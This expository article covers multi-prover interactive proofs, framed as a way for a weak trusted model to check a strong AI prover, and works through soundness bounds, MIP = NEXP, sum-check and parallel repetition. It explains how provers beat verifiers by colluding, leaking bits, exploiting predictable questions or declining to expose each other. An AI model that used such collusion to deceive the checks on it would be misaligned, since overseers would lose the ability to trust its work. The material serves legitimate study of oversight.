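# Multi-prover proof systems and collusion: what a weak verifier can guarantee

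## Provers, verifiers and three meanings of collusion

A multi-prover interactive proof is a procedure in which a verifier with little computing power checks a claim by questioning two or more powerful provers that it does not trust. Computer scientists defined the single-prover version in 1985, and Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues added more provers in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988). They had cryptography in mind, but the idea soon became part of computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems take. AI researchers have since taken it up because people increasingly rely on systems whose work they cannot check themselves.

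Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give an example from programming. A strong AI model writes a program to meet a specification in ordinary language. The program may be correct, but nobody can follow how the model arrived at it. A weaker, trusted model, which could not have solved the task by itself, must decide whether the program meets the specification. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that it is impractical to translate the specification into a form that standard verification software would accept, so the weaker model has to learn what it can by asking questions.

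The strong model is the prover here, the weak one is the verifier, and the claim is "this program meets this specification". At the end of the exchange the verifier accepts the claim or rejects it. A proof system has to meet two conditions, each with a small allowance for error:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε.
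- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the prover does.

The soundness error is the smallest valid δ, which is the highest probability with which any prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. The definition also requires ε + δ to be less than 1. Otherwise a verifier could satisfy it by ignoring the prover and accepting every claim with some fixed probability p, which gives an error of 1 − p on true claims and p on false ones.

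The two conditions are deliberately asymmetric, since completeness concerns only a prover that follows the protocol, while soundness concerns every possible prover, including ones nobody has thought of. Soundness is therefore very hard to establish by experiment. A verifier that has caught the bugs planted by a hundred different provers may still miss one planted by the next. Hammond and Adam-Day trained networks as both provers and verifiers, and they warn that their method lacks the strength of the theorems behind it and that nobody should take it as a guarantee of safety.

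Quanta Magazine's *Landmark Computer Science Proof Cascades Through Physics and Math* gives an example of how a verifier can test a claim by asking questions instead of checking it directly. A colour-blind verifier holds two marbles, and a prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier mixes them up behind its back, shows them again and asks which is which. The prover is always right if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and is then wrong half the time. The soundness error is 1/2 after one round, 1/1024 after ten and less than one in a million after twenty.

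*MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes the mathematical counterpart. The prover claims that two graphs (sets of dots with lines between them) cannot be made identical by relabelling the dots. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. Nobody knows whether such claims always have a short written proof, but the prover can convince the verifier by sending one bit per round.

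The exact thresholds matter little because repetition shrinks errors quickly. Ben-Or and colleagues require the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, require an error below 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the input length, and note that running a protocol several times in a row reduces a constant error to that level.

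### Which claims a verifier can check

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input size, n. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon exceeds what any computer can handle. The table lists the classes from smallest to largest, with examples for P, NP and EXP from Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems*.

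| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does this social network contain 50 people who are all friends with one another? |
| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Is a formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." true, when each letter stands for true or false? |
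| EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time | Which player has the advantage in this chess position, on a board of any size? |
| NEXP | Problems in which every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, and that a computer can check in exponential time | Can three colours cover the dots of a graph so that every line joins two different colours, when the graph is too big to write out and a short program describes it? |
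| RE | Problems in which a computer can confirm every "yes" in finite time, but may run for ever on a "no" | Does this program ever stop? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P and that NEXP is larger than NP. RE is larger than all the others, because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) reports that most researchers believe PSPACE, EXP and NEXP all differ, but no one has proved it.

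A single prover who answers over polynomially many rounds can prove any true claim in PSPACE to a polynomial-time verifier, and nothing outside it. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. The verifier needs coin tosses. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and that transcript would be an NP proof.

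Complexity theorists also use oracles, which are black boxes that answer questions. For instance, a polynomial-time machine with an oracle for NP gets the answer to the question about 50 friends in a single step. Fortnow and colleagues use an oracle to represent a prover who settles every answer before the first question arrives. An ordinary prover can instead adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard.

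A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle. Not all theorems relativise. A proof may depend on breaking a computation into small steps, and an oracle query can't be broken down this way. This matters when a claim rests on something like a person's judgement, which the verifier can consult but cannot break down.

### Suspects and lawyers

"Collusion" can mean three things, and a defence against one may not protect against another. Provers can agree on a joint strategy before questioning starts, possibly using shared random bits (prior agreement). They can pass information to each other during questioning, in breach of their isolation (leakage). Where the verifier relies on provers to expose each other's errors, they can leave those errors unchallenged (failure to compete).

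Ben-Or and colleagues compare their provers to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and whom an interrogator then questions in separate rooms. The suspects may rehearse as much as they like beforehand, but a numerical example can show why rehearsal need not defeat the interrogator.

Suppose two suspects say they walked from the station to the theatre, leaving at 8:00 and arriving at 8:10, but the shortest route takes eleven minutes. The detective can check on a map whether two street corners are one minute apart, but she has no time to search for whole routes. She picks a random minute t from 0 to 9 and asks the first suspect where he was then. She then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask the second suspect about minute t or minute t + 1. Their answers must match if she asked about the same minute, and must be corners one minute apart if she asked about consecutive minutes.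 Any answer for minute 0 must be the station, and any answer for minute 10 the theatre.

This makes twenty equally likely pairs of questions. If a plan passed all twenty, the suspects' answers would link up into a ten-minute walk, and there is no such walk. So every plan fails on at least one pair. The best plan is to memorise the real eleven-minute route with one corner left out, which fails on exactly one. The soundness error is therefore 19/20, however well the suspects rehearse. Using shared dice to choose a plan does not help, because every plan fails at least one time in twenty. If the detective repeats the test a hundred times with fresh questions, the suspects pass all hundred with a probability of about 0.6%.

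Suppose one bit leaks, and the second suspect learns whether his partner's minute was odd or even. If the detective asks him about minute 6, he knows that his partner was asked about minute 5 or minute 6, and the leaked bit tells him which. The two have agreed beforehand that the first suspect will say "the station" for minute 0, a corner next to the theatre for minute 9, and some fixed corner for each of the other minutes. When the minutes match, the second suspect gives the same corner as his partner. When they don't, he names a corner one minute away from it (the theatre, if the question is about minute 10). They pass every time, however often the detective repeats the test. In the extreme case, where all provers see all messages, Chen and colleagues point out that the system amounts to one with a single prover.

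The comparison with a police station misleads in one respect. If a ten-minute route existed and the suspects simply hadn't taken it, they could memorize it and the detective would never find out, because her questions test only whether such a walk is possible. Prior agreement is harmless only if no set of answers can pass every check when the claim is false, and finding questions with that property takes work.

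Failure to compete belongs to a different setting, more like a courtroom where two opposing lawyers sit in the same room and hear everything. The judge cannot examine every document, so she relies on each lawyer to point out what is wrong with the other's case. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer produces a contract with a forged signature, and the defendant's lawyer could prove the forgery. If the two have made a deal, the defendant's lawyer keeps quiet, and the judge takes the silence as a sign that the contract is genuine. She needed the lawyers to want different outcomes. Putting them in separate rooms would not have helped, because they had no need to exchange anything during the hearing.

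Complexity theorists call this arrangement a refereed game. As Chen and colleagues describe it, one prover is always honest and the other always tries to mislead, so the definition rules out a deal between them. Debate between AI systems relies on the same kind of rivalry. A friendly understanding between provers would ruin a refereed game, but it is an ordinary part of a multi-prover proof, where the provers are on the same side. Hammond and Adam-Day build this shared interest into their two-prover version by giving both provers the same loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce.

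### Where the model came from

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else, meaning that the verifier could have generated a record of the conversation without the prover's help. Earlier work had shown that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof with one prover, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that any exist. Ben-Or and colleagues observed that there were few candidates, almost all from number theory, so a fast method for problems such as factoring large numbers would have undone the result. It also did not look possible to drop the assumption and keep one prover, because one-prover perfect zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP would have consequences in complexity theory that most theorists consider very unlikely.

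So they changed the setting and replaced the unproven assumption with physical separation. Their example is a bank customer who identifies himself with two cards, at a machine that keeps the cards from communicating once they are inserted.

The central device is a sealed envelope for a bit m (0 or 1). The provers share a secret random number r, equal to 0, 1 or 2. To seal the bit, the verifier tosses a coin and tells the first prover the result. The first prover replies with m + r for heads and m − r for tails, counting modulo 3 (so that 3 becomes 0). Since r is random, the reply is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whichever bit is inside, so the verifier learns nothing about m. To open the envelope, the verifier asks the second prover for r and works out m. To change the bit, the second prover must name a false r, but the false value that works after heads differs from the one that works after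 tails. He has not seen the coin, so he succeeds at most half the time. If the provers seal the same bit n times, the chance falls to 2⁻ⁿ. But if the first prover can tell the second how the coin fell, the second can make the envelope show either bit.

With such envelopes, the provers can show that a graph has a round trip through all its dots without revealing the trip. The first prover seals a scrambled copy of the graph. The verifier then tosses another coin and asks the second prover either to open everything and explain the scrambling, or to open only the lines in the trip. Provers without a trip will fail one of these requests unless they can tamper with an envelope. An honest pair gives nothing away, because the verifier sees only one of the two answers and could have made it up. The method works for every problem in NP, because each can be translated into this one.

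Isolating the provers protects only the verifier's confidence in the claim. Ben-Or and colleagues note that the zero-knowledge property holds even if the provers communicate. They left open whether a second prover lets the verifier check claims that one prover could not prove. By 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown that two isolated provers can prove everything in NEXP.

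## A two-prover test worked through

The proof of that theorem is long, but one part of it is a cross-check between two provers that a three-variable formula can illustrate.

### The claim and the questions

The formula has three variables, x, y and z, each either true or false. Each clause joins all three with "or" and may put "not" in front of any of them, as in "x or y or not z". A clause is true if at least one of its three parts is true, so only one combination of values makes it false. For "x or y or not z", that combination is x false, y false and z true. Since each variable can appear with or without "not", there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible clauses, and the formula contains all eight. The provers claim that the formula is satisfiable, which means that some choice of values makes every clause true.

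The claim is false. Each of the eight possible combinations of values for the variables makes exactly one of the eight clauses false. For instance, if all three variables are true, "not x or not y or not z" is false and the other seven clauses are true.

The verifier tests the claim with two provers, A and B:

1. It picks one of the eight clauses at random and sends it to A.
2. It picks one of the three variables in that clause at random and sends only the variable's name to B.
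3. A replies with a value for each variable in its clause, and B replies with a value for its one variable.
4. The verifier accepts if A's values make the clause true and B's value matches the one A gave for the same variable.

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) calls this the clause/variable game. If the formula is satisfiable, the provers can agree on values that make every clause true and answer from those values, so they always pass and the test has perfect completeness.

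A formula this small doesn't need two provers. Each of A's replies covers all three variables, so the verifier could check one reply against all eight clauses and see that the claim is false. In a formula with a million variables, each of A's replies covers only three of them, so the verifier can't do this. The two-prover test still works, and the verifier still reads only four true-or-false values per round.

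### Why one prover is not enough

If the verifier questioned only A, A would pass every time. Each clause is easy to satisfy by itself, so A could choose values to suit each clause, making x true for one and false for the next. The verifier could catch A only if A had to answer every question from one fixed list of values. Any such list violates one clause in eight, so the verifier would then reject with probability 1/8.

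B is told only the name of a variable, never the clause, so it can be asked just three different questions. A plan for B is therefore the fixed list, with one value each for x, y and z. Chen and colleagues make the same observation about a protocol of their own, in which a prover who answers a single question has in effect committed to a whole table of answers. A doesn't know which of its three values the verifier will compare with B's, so it risks a mismatch whenever it departs from B's list.

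*Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) traces this technique to Fortnow and colleagues, who used a second prover to make the first behave like an oracle or risk detection. The verifier would catch the lie one time in eight with a real oracle, but it does so much less often with B.

### The best the provers can do

Take any list of values for B, and call the one clause that it breaks the bad clause. The verifier sends the bad clause to A with probability 1/8. If A repeats B's values, the clause is false and the verifier rejects. A therefore has to change at least one of the three values, and the verifier asks B about a changed variable with probability at least 1/3. So the verifier catches the provers with probability at least

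1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24,

and they pass with probability at most 23/24, or about 95.8%.

The provers can reach this figure with the plan below. B answers "true" to everything. A does the same unless it receives the bad clause, in which case it changes x to false. T stands for true and F for false, and the values are in the order x, y, z.

| Clause sent to A | Values that break it | A's reply | Question to B that exposes the lie |
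|---|---|---|---|
| x or y or z | F F F | T T T | none |
| x or y or not z | F F T | T T T | none |
| x or not y or z | F T F | T T T | none |
| x or not y or not z | F T T | T T T | none |
| not x or y or z | T F F | T T T | none |
| not x or y or not z | T F T | T T T | none |
| not x or not y or z | T T F | T T T | none |
| not x or not y or not z | T T T | F T T | x |

There are 8 × 3 = 24 equally likely pairs of questions, and this plan fails on one of them. Since no plan does better, the soundness error is exactly 23/24.

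A can give any of eight replies to each of eight clauses, so A has 8⁸ = 16,777,216 plans. B has eight plans, which makes about 134 million joint plans. A computer could try them all, but that is unnecessary because the proof covers every joint plan: it starts from an arbitrary list for B and allows A to do anything.

Exactly 24 of these plans pass 23 times out of 24. B can use any of the eight lists, and A can then change any one of the three values when it receives the bad clause. Each of the 24 fails on a different pair of questions.

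### Prior agreement and shared dice

Rehearsal does help the provers. Suppose they had never met and B tossed a coin to choose its answer. A could always satisfy its clause, but B's value would match A's only half the time, so they would pass with probability 1/2. Agreeing on the plan in the table raises this to 23/24.

The soundness error already includes that gain. However long the provers prepare, the result is a joint plan, and no joint plan passes with probability greater than 23/24. The provers may know the formula, the rules and the probability of every question, as Cleve and colleagues allow in their definition of such games. A verifier that relies on the 23/24 bound therefore has no reason to prevent the provers from meeting beforehand.

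As with the two suspects, shared dice do not help the provers. Suppose they roll a die to choose a plan, and the plan for each result r passes with probability p(r), which is at most 23/24. Their overall chance of passing is the average of the p(r), weighted by how likely each result is, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, if one plan passes with probability 23/24 and another with probability 21/24, choosing between them by a coin toss gives 22/24, which is worse than always following the first plan.

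The same reasoning covers coins that each prover tosses alone, because the provers could toss them in advance and treat the results as more shared bits. Aaronson et al. and Cleve et al. both use this averaging argument to consider only plans without randomness. The argument applies to ordinary random bits, but Cleve et al. show that it fails for provers who share entangled quantum particles.

If the provers choose at random among their 24 best plans, with equal probability, they fail one time in 24 on every pair of questions, instead of always failing on one pair and never on the other 23. Their average success rate is still 23/24.

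### Why the questions must be random and private

A verifier whose questions are predictable can't catch cheating provers. Suppose it publishes a schedule of 24 rounds that covers every pair of questions once. The provers know which pair is coming in each round, so they choose one of their best plans that succeeds on that pair and fails elsewhere. They pass all 24 rounds, although the verifier has checked every clause against every variable.

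The verifier should also make all 24 pairs equally likely. Suppose it sends one clause half the time and divides the other half evenly among the remaining seven. Each of those seven clauses then has probability 1/14, and each pair that includes it has probability 1/42. The provers can choose a plan that fails only on one of those pairs, so the verifier catches them once in 42 rounds on average. Any other uneven choice also helps the provers, because at least one pair then has a probability below 1/24 and they have a plan that fails only on that pair.

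Choosing the questions at random doesn't help if B learns which clause A received. The provers can agree beforehand on A's reply to every clause, as in the table, and B can look up that reply and repeat the value A gives. A always satisfies its clause and B always matches A, so they pass every time. One bit telling B whether A received the bad clause would be enough, as in the detective's test.

A leak in the other direction is just as damaging. B answers "true" to everything, and A learns which variable B was asked about. When A receives the bad clause, it changes one of the other two variables. If the verifier asked B about x, A changes y, and the verifier finds that their values for x agree.

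B learns nothing about A's clause from its question, because every clause in this formula contains all three variables. In a longer formula, B would learn that A's clause contains the variable B was asked about. The bound already allows for this, since it lets B's answer depend on its question in any way.

The verifier can also spoil the test by letting one prover's answer influence the other's question. Suppose it reads A's answer first, then asks B only about variables that A called true. Under the plan in the table, A calls x false when it receives the bad clause, so the verifier never asks B about x in that case, and the provers always pass without communicating. The verifier avoids this by choosing both questions before it reads any answer. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) describes a two-prover test of whether a graph can be coloured with three colours. Its questions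 also do not depend on the answers, so the provers cannot use them to pass messages.

### Repeating the test

Liars can pass this test 95.8% of the time, so a single round is weak evidence for the claim. The verifier can repeat the test, drawing fresh questions for each round and waiting for both answers before starting the next, and accept the claim only if the provers pass every round. Liars then pass all k rounds with probability at most (23/24)ᵏ. *The Hilbertian Tensor Norm and Entangled Two-Prover Games* (2010) gives the general rule that the best chance of winning N rounds of a game in sequence is the best chance of winning one round, raised to the power N.

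The rule holds even if the provers remember earlier rounds and change their plan as they go. Suppose they have passed ten rounds. In the eleventh, A must answer a new clause without knowing B's variable, and B must answer for a variable without knowing A's clause. Whatever they remember, their behaviour in this round amounts to one of the 134 million plans. The new questions are independent of the old ones, so that plan passes with probability at most 23/24.

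The verifier needs 17 rounds for an error below one half, 26 for one below the one third that Ben-Or and colleagues require, 109 for one below 1%, and 325 for one below one in a million. It reads four true-or-false values per round, or 1,300 over 325 rounds.

These figures assume that the provers stay isolated in every round. If B can see A's clause from the start, the provers pass all 109 rounds. If B can see it only after round 50, their chance of passing all 109 is about 12%, because only the first 50 rounds test them. In either case, if the provers pass, the verifier sees 109 correct answers in a row and cannot detect the leak from them.

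Repetition also gives honest provers more chances to make a mistake. In this test, provers with a true claim never fail, so the verifier can require every round to pass without rejecting them. If they failed one round in a hundred, they would pass all 109 only about a third of the time. The verifier would then have to tolerate a few failures and run more rounds to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 24.

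If the verifier sends all 109 clauses to A and all 109 variables to B at once to save time, each prover could fit every answer to its whole list of questions, as *The Aldous--Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) points out, and the errors no longer simply multiply.

### Longer formulas

The same reasoning works for any unsatisfiable formula with three variables in each clause. If there are m clauses, the verifier has 3m equally likely pairs of questions, and every plan fails on at least one of them. Cleve and colleagues conclude that the provers pass with probability at most 1 − 1/(3m), which is 23/24 when m is 8. This guarantee is poor for a long formula. If some choice of values satisfies all but one of a million clauses, the verifier would catch the provers about once in three million rounds, and would need about 13.8 million rounds to bring the error below 1%. The graph-colouring test has the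 same weakness, since its proven chance of detection is 1/(12n) for a graph with n lines.

The provers' chance of passing depends less on the formula's length than on the share of its clauses that every choice of values must break. Aaronson and colleagues show that if this share is at least ε, the provers pass with probability at most 1 − ε/3. In the eight-clause formula ε is 1/8, so the bound is again 23/24. *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) describes the corresponding way to cheat. B answers from the list of values that breaks the fewest clauses. When A receives a broken clause, it contradicts B on one variable, which goes unnoticed if the verifier asked B about another.

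No formula of this kind gives the verifier better odds than the one with eight clauses. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) explains that random values satisfy a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so every such formula has an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of its clauses. If both provers answer from that assignment, but A changes one value whenever its clause is unsatisfied, they pass with probability at least 23/24.

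With a longer formula, the verifier also has to link its two questions by drawing B's variable from the clause it sends to A. In the eight-clause formula it could choose the clause and the variable independently, since every clause contains every variable. With 10,000 variables, an independently chosen variable would appear in A's clause only 3 times in 10,000, and the rest of the time the verifier would have nothing to compare.

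Aaronson and colleagues found a way to keep the questions independent, but it requires longer messages. The verifier sends A a random list of clauses and B a random list of variables. With n variables in total, each list has on the order of √n entries, or on the order of a hundred when n is 10,000. At that size, there is a fair chance that a variable on B's list appears in a clause on A's list, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday. The verifier compares the provers' answers wherever this happens. However, each prover now sees a whole list and could adapt its answers to it. Aaronson and colleagues rule this out by showing how to turn any successful way of cheating with lists into one that works in the original test.

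Their method, like the original test, needs a formula in which every choice of values breaks at least a fixed share of the clauses. The formula for a false claim may be nearly satisfiable, so the verifier first uses the PCP theorem to turn it into one that is far from satisfiable.

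## What two separated provers can prove, and at what cost

In a long formula, the clause-and-variable test may catch a lie only once in millions of rounds. It is useless for claims in NEXP, whose formulas are exponentially long. If a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ variables and the provers' values break a single clause, the verifier will almost certainly miss that clause. However, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that two isolated provers can prove any true claim in NEXP to a polynomial-time verifier. They write the theorem as MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems that have multi-prover interactive proofs.

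### Two provers as one fixed oracle

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Fortnow and colleagues, which shows that isolated provers can prove exactly the same claims as an untrusted oracle whose answers are all fixed before the verifier tosses a coin. Such an oracle amounts to an enormous written proof in which the verifier can look up any entry but has time for only a few.

To replace the oracle with two provers, the verifier puts all its questions to prover A, then picks one of them at random and puts it to prover B. It rejects if the two answers differ, or if A's answers would have made it reject the oracle. As in the eight-clause test, B's plan is a fixed table of answers, which is just what an oracle is. If the claim is false, this table would convince the verifier with probability at most δ. The rest of the time, A has to depart from the table at least once to be convincing. If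 the verifier asks q questions, it checks that answer with B with probability at least 1/q. It therefore catches the provers with probability at least

(1 − δ)/q.

The eight-clause test is an example, with q = 3 and δ = 7/8, which again gives 1/24.

Since q is at most polynomial, the verifier can repeat this often enough to make the error tiny. Babai and colleagues point out that the provers may talk to each other between repetitions, so they need to be isolated only during each one.

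An oracle can also replace any number of provers. The verifier asks the oracle how prover 3, for example, would reply given the messages sent to it so far. If the claim is true, the oracle can contain the honest provers' replies. If the claim is false, no oracle can fool the verifier more often than dishonest provers could, because they could agree beforehand to answer from that same oracle.

The guarantee depends on this equivalence, which lets the verifier, with B's help, use any test that works on a fixed table. The verifier cannot do this with a single prover who adapts to the questions. Babai and colleagues attribute the apparent jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this difference.

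### Why nothing beyond NEXP is provable

Fortnow and colleagues also use the oracle to find the upper limit on what the provers can prove. A verifier that runs for nᵏ steps can only ask questions of up to nᵏ bits. There are fewer than 2^(nᵏ + 1) such questions, so a table with an answer to each is an exponentially long certificate. A computer checks the certificate by running the verifier against the table once for every possible sequence of coin tosses, and approves it if the verifier accepts in more than half the runs. This works because for a true claim some table makes the verifier accept almost every time, while for a false claim the verifier rejects every table almost every time.

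The whole check takes exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP by definition. Adding provers or rounds does not let a system handle problems outside NEXP, as long as the verifier runs in polynomial time. Isolated provers therefore cannot prove every true claim that a program eventually stops, unless they share entangled particles.

### Turning the certificate into a polynomial

To prove the other half of the theorem, Babai and colleagues turn a claim in NEXP into a formula with three variables in each clause. The formula has 2ˢ variables, each named by a string of s bits. If s is 100, there are 2³⁰³ possible clauses, and a short program determines which of them belong to the formula. The certificate is a table C that gives every variable the value 0 (false) or 1 (true).

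The verifier needs to check that C satisfies every clause, which it cannot do by sampling clauses. Babai and colleagues therefore translate logic into arithmetic, where "and" becomes multiplication and "not g" becomes 1 − g. For example, the expression (1 − x)(1 − y)z equals 1 when the values break the clause "x or y or not z", and 0 otherwise. They can translate the short program that lists the clauses in the same way. The result is a polynomial that has to be zero for each of 2ᵐ combinations of zeros and ones, where m is polynomial in the input length.

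To check all these combinations at once, the verifier asks for their sum. With ordinary integers, Babai and colleagues square the terms so that they cannot cancel. They also adapt the method to finite fields, which are finite number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the integers modulo 101. The numbers stay small, but terms can cancel, since 101 broken clauses would add up to 0 modulo 101. To guard against this, the verifier picks a random field element α and multiplies the terms by different powers of α. If any term is nonzero, the weighted sum is a nonzero polynomial in α of degree below 2ᵐ. In a field with more than 2ᵐ⁺¹ elements, it is zero for at most half of the choices of α.

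Babai and colleagues also turn the certificate C into a polynomial, extending it from zeros and ones to other field elements. They use the only polynomial that matches C and is linear in each variable (a multilinear polynomial). Suppose the names have two bits, x and y, and C is 0 for the name 01 and 1 for the other three. The polynomial is then 1 − y + xy. If the value for 00 changes from 1 to 0, the polynomial becomes x. Modulo 101, these two polynomials differ at 10,000 of the 10,201 points, so changing one of the four entries changes 98% of the extended table, and a single random lookup will usually reveal the change.

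### Checking an exponentially long sum

The verifier cannot add up 2ᵐ terms, but one prover can convince it of the total using the sum-check protocol. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced this protocol for single-prover proofs, and Babai and colleagues use a variant of it.

A sum with eight terms shows how it works. The polynomial h = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)z equals 1 when "x or y or not z" is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all eight combinations of values is 7. Suppose A claims the sum is 8, and all arithmetic is modulo 101.

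The verifier first asks A to add up the terms over y and z, leaving x open. The correct result is the line 3 + x, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7. A needs them to add up to 8, so A has to send a different line, such as 3 + 2x. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 20. A's line gives 43 at x = 20, so A now has to defend 43 as the sum over y and z, although the correct sum is 23. The verifier does the same for y and then for z.

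| Round | Correct line | A's line | Verifier's random choice | Correct value | A's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + x | 3 + 2x | x = 20 | 23 | 43 |
| 2 | 21 − 19y | 21 + y | y = 50 | 81 | 71 |
| 3 | 1 − 22z | 1 + 69z | z = 7 | 49 | 80 |

In every round, the values of A's line at 0 and 1 add up to the number A has to defend, so the verifier finds nothing wrong. But once no variables are left, the verifier computes h(20, 50, 7) itself, gets 49 instead of 80, and rejects.

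A escapes detection only if one of the random choices falls where A's line crosses the correct one. The chance is 1 in 101 per round, or about 3% over the three rounds. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with m variables and N numbers to choose from, A's chance is at most dm/N. The protocol needs one round per variable, so a sum with 2³⁰⁰ terms takes 300 rounds.

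For a claim in NEXP, the verifier can't do the last step alone, because the final value depends on the certificate. Each clause has three variables, so the verifier has to look up the certificate's polynomial at three random points, using the two provers as an oracle.

### Forcing the answers to fit one polynomial

The sum-check works only if the oracle contains a low-degree polynomial. If the oracle could contain any table, the provers could try to fill it with values that make A's lies pass the check.

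The verifier therefore begins with a separate test. A multilinear polynomial is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. For each variable, the verifier picks random lines along which only that variable changes, looks up several random points on each line, and checks that the values fit a linear function. A table that holds a multilinear polynomial always passes.

The hard part is showing that a table that looks linear along most lines is close to one multilinear polynomial everywhere. Babai and colleagues build that polynomial first on lines, then on planes, then on blocks of more dimensions. Small errors could accumulate at each stage, so they prove that if a table is close to linear along most lines and agrees with a multilinear polynomial on at least half the points, it agrees with that polynomial almost everywhere. The points where the two disagree make up at most half the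 table, and any set of that size or smaller has many lines running out of it. If the table disagreed with the polynomial on a large set, many lines would start inside the set and end outside it, and few of those lines could look linear.

The test may miss a small number of forged entries, but they are of little use to the provers. If 1% of the table is forged, the three random lookups at the end hit a forged entry at most 3% of the time.

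The result was unexpected because Fortnow and colleagues had found an oracle relative to which such proofs fail even for much simpler claims, which led researchers to suspect that multi-prover proofs were much weaker. Babai and colleagues note that the result was also the first to show that problems with no polynomial-time algorithm can have efficiently checkable proofs. Nobody can show this for single-prover proofs without assuming that P and PSPACE differ.

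### The PCP theorem

Most practical claims have certificates that a computer can write down, so researchers looked for a version of the theorem for NP. According to *Lecture 26*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, this effort eventually produced the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem.

In such a proof the verifier tosses coins to choose a few bits of a written certificate and reads only those bits. As Fortnow and colleagues explain, by the equivalence with an oracle, MIP = NEXP describes a verifier that uses polynomially many coins and reads polynomially many bits. In the PCP theorem, which is about NP, the number of coins grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and the number of bits read is constant. The verifier accepts every correct certificate and rejects any certificate for a false claim with probability at least 1/2.

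For formulas, the theorem provides a polynomial-time translation that keeps satisfiable formulas satisfiable. It turns an unsatisfiable formula into one in which every choice of values violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses, where ε is the same for formulas of every length. The translation spreads errors out, much as the polynomial encoding turned one changed entry into a change to 98% of the table.

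*The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation*, course notes from the University of Washington, applies the clause-and-variable test to the translated formula. The verifier then catches a lie with probability at least ε/3, however long the formula is. If ε were 1%, the verifier would need 1,380 rounds to bring the error below 1%. Without the translation, it might need 13.8 million rounds for a formula with a million clauses.

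### Asking many questions at once

All these protocols reduce the error by repetition, and repeating them in sequence takes many rounds. But one round with two provers is enough for everything in NEXP, a result that Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits to Feige and Lovász. Fortnow and colleagues had earlier claimed that a few rounds suffice, but they had to withdraw their proof because they had assumed that when a verifier asks the questions of many rounds at once, the provers' chances of passing multiply as they do in sequence.

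Repeating a test in parallel does not always square the provers' best chance of passing. Suppose the verifier sends a random bit a to one prover and a random bit b to the other. They reply with bits c and d, and pass if exactly one of the statements "a or c is 1" and "b or d is 1" is true. Their best chance of passing is 1/2. If the verifier runs two independent copies of this test at once, the provers can pass both with probability greater than 1/4. Each prover replies 0, 0 if it receives 0, 0, and replies 1, 1 otherwise. They then pass both tests whenever exactly one of them receives 0, 0, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

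With this plan, the provers pass each test 3/8 of the time instead of the 1/2 they could achieve, but they always pass both tests or fail both. They can arrange this because each prover sees both of its questions before answering either. Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition* mentions a more extreme game, constructed by Feige, in which the chance of winning two copies played at once is as high as the chance of winning one.

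In 1998, Ran Raz proved that asking more questions at once always helps, which had not been obvious. If the provers' best chance of passing one test is below 1, their chance of passing n copies at once falls exponentially with n. The rate depends only on the best chance for one test and the length of the answers.

Holenstein's simpler proof also uses shared dice. Suppose the provers can pass many copies at once too often. Then, given that they have passed a certain group of copies, they must pass some other copy with a probability above the single-test limit. Two provers who face only a single test could treat it as that other copy. They would use their shared dice to invent the questions for all the remaining copies, so that the whole set looks like one in which they have already passed the first group, and then answer as they would in the large game. They would then beat the single-test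 limit, which is impossible. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that two provers who each know only their own question can invent matching sets without talking to each other.

The table lists three bounds that Rao (2010) states in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*. The provers' best chance of passing one test is 1 − ε, each answer is at most c bits long, and α is a positive constant that may differ from row to row.

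| Proved by | Applies to | The provers pass n copies at once with probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | any test with two provers | (1 − ε/2)^(α ε³² n / c) |
| Holenstein | any test with two provers | (1 − ε/2)^(α ε² n / c) |
| Rao | projection games | (1 − ε/2)^(α ε n) |

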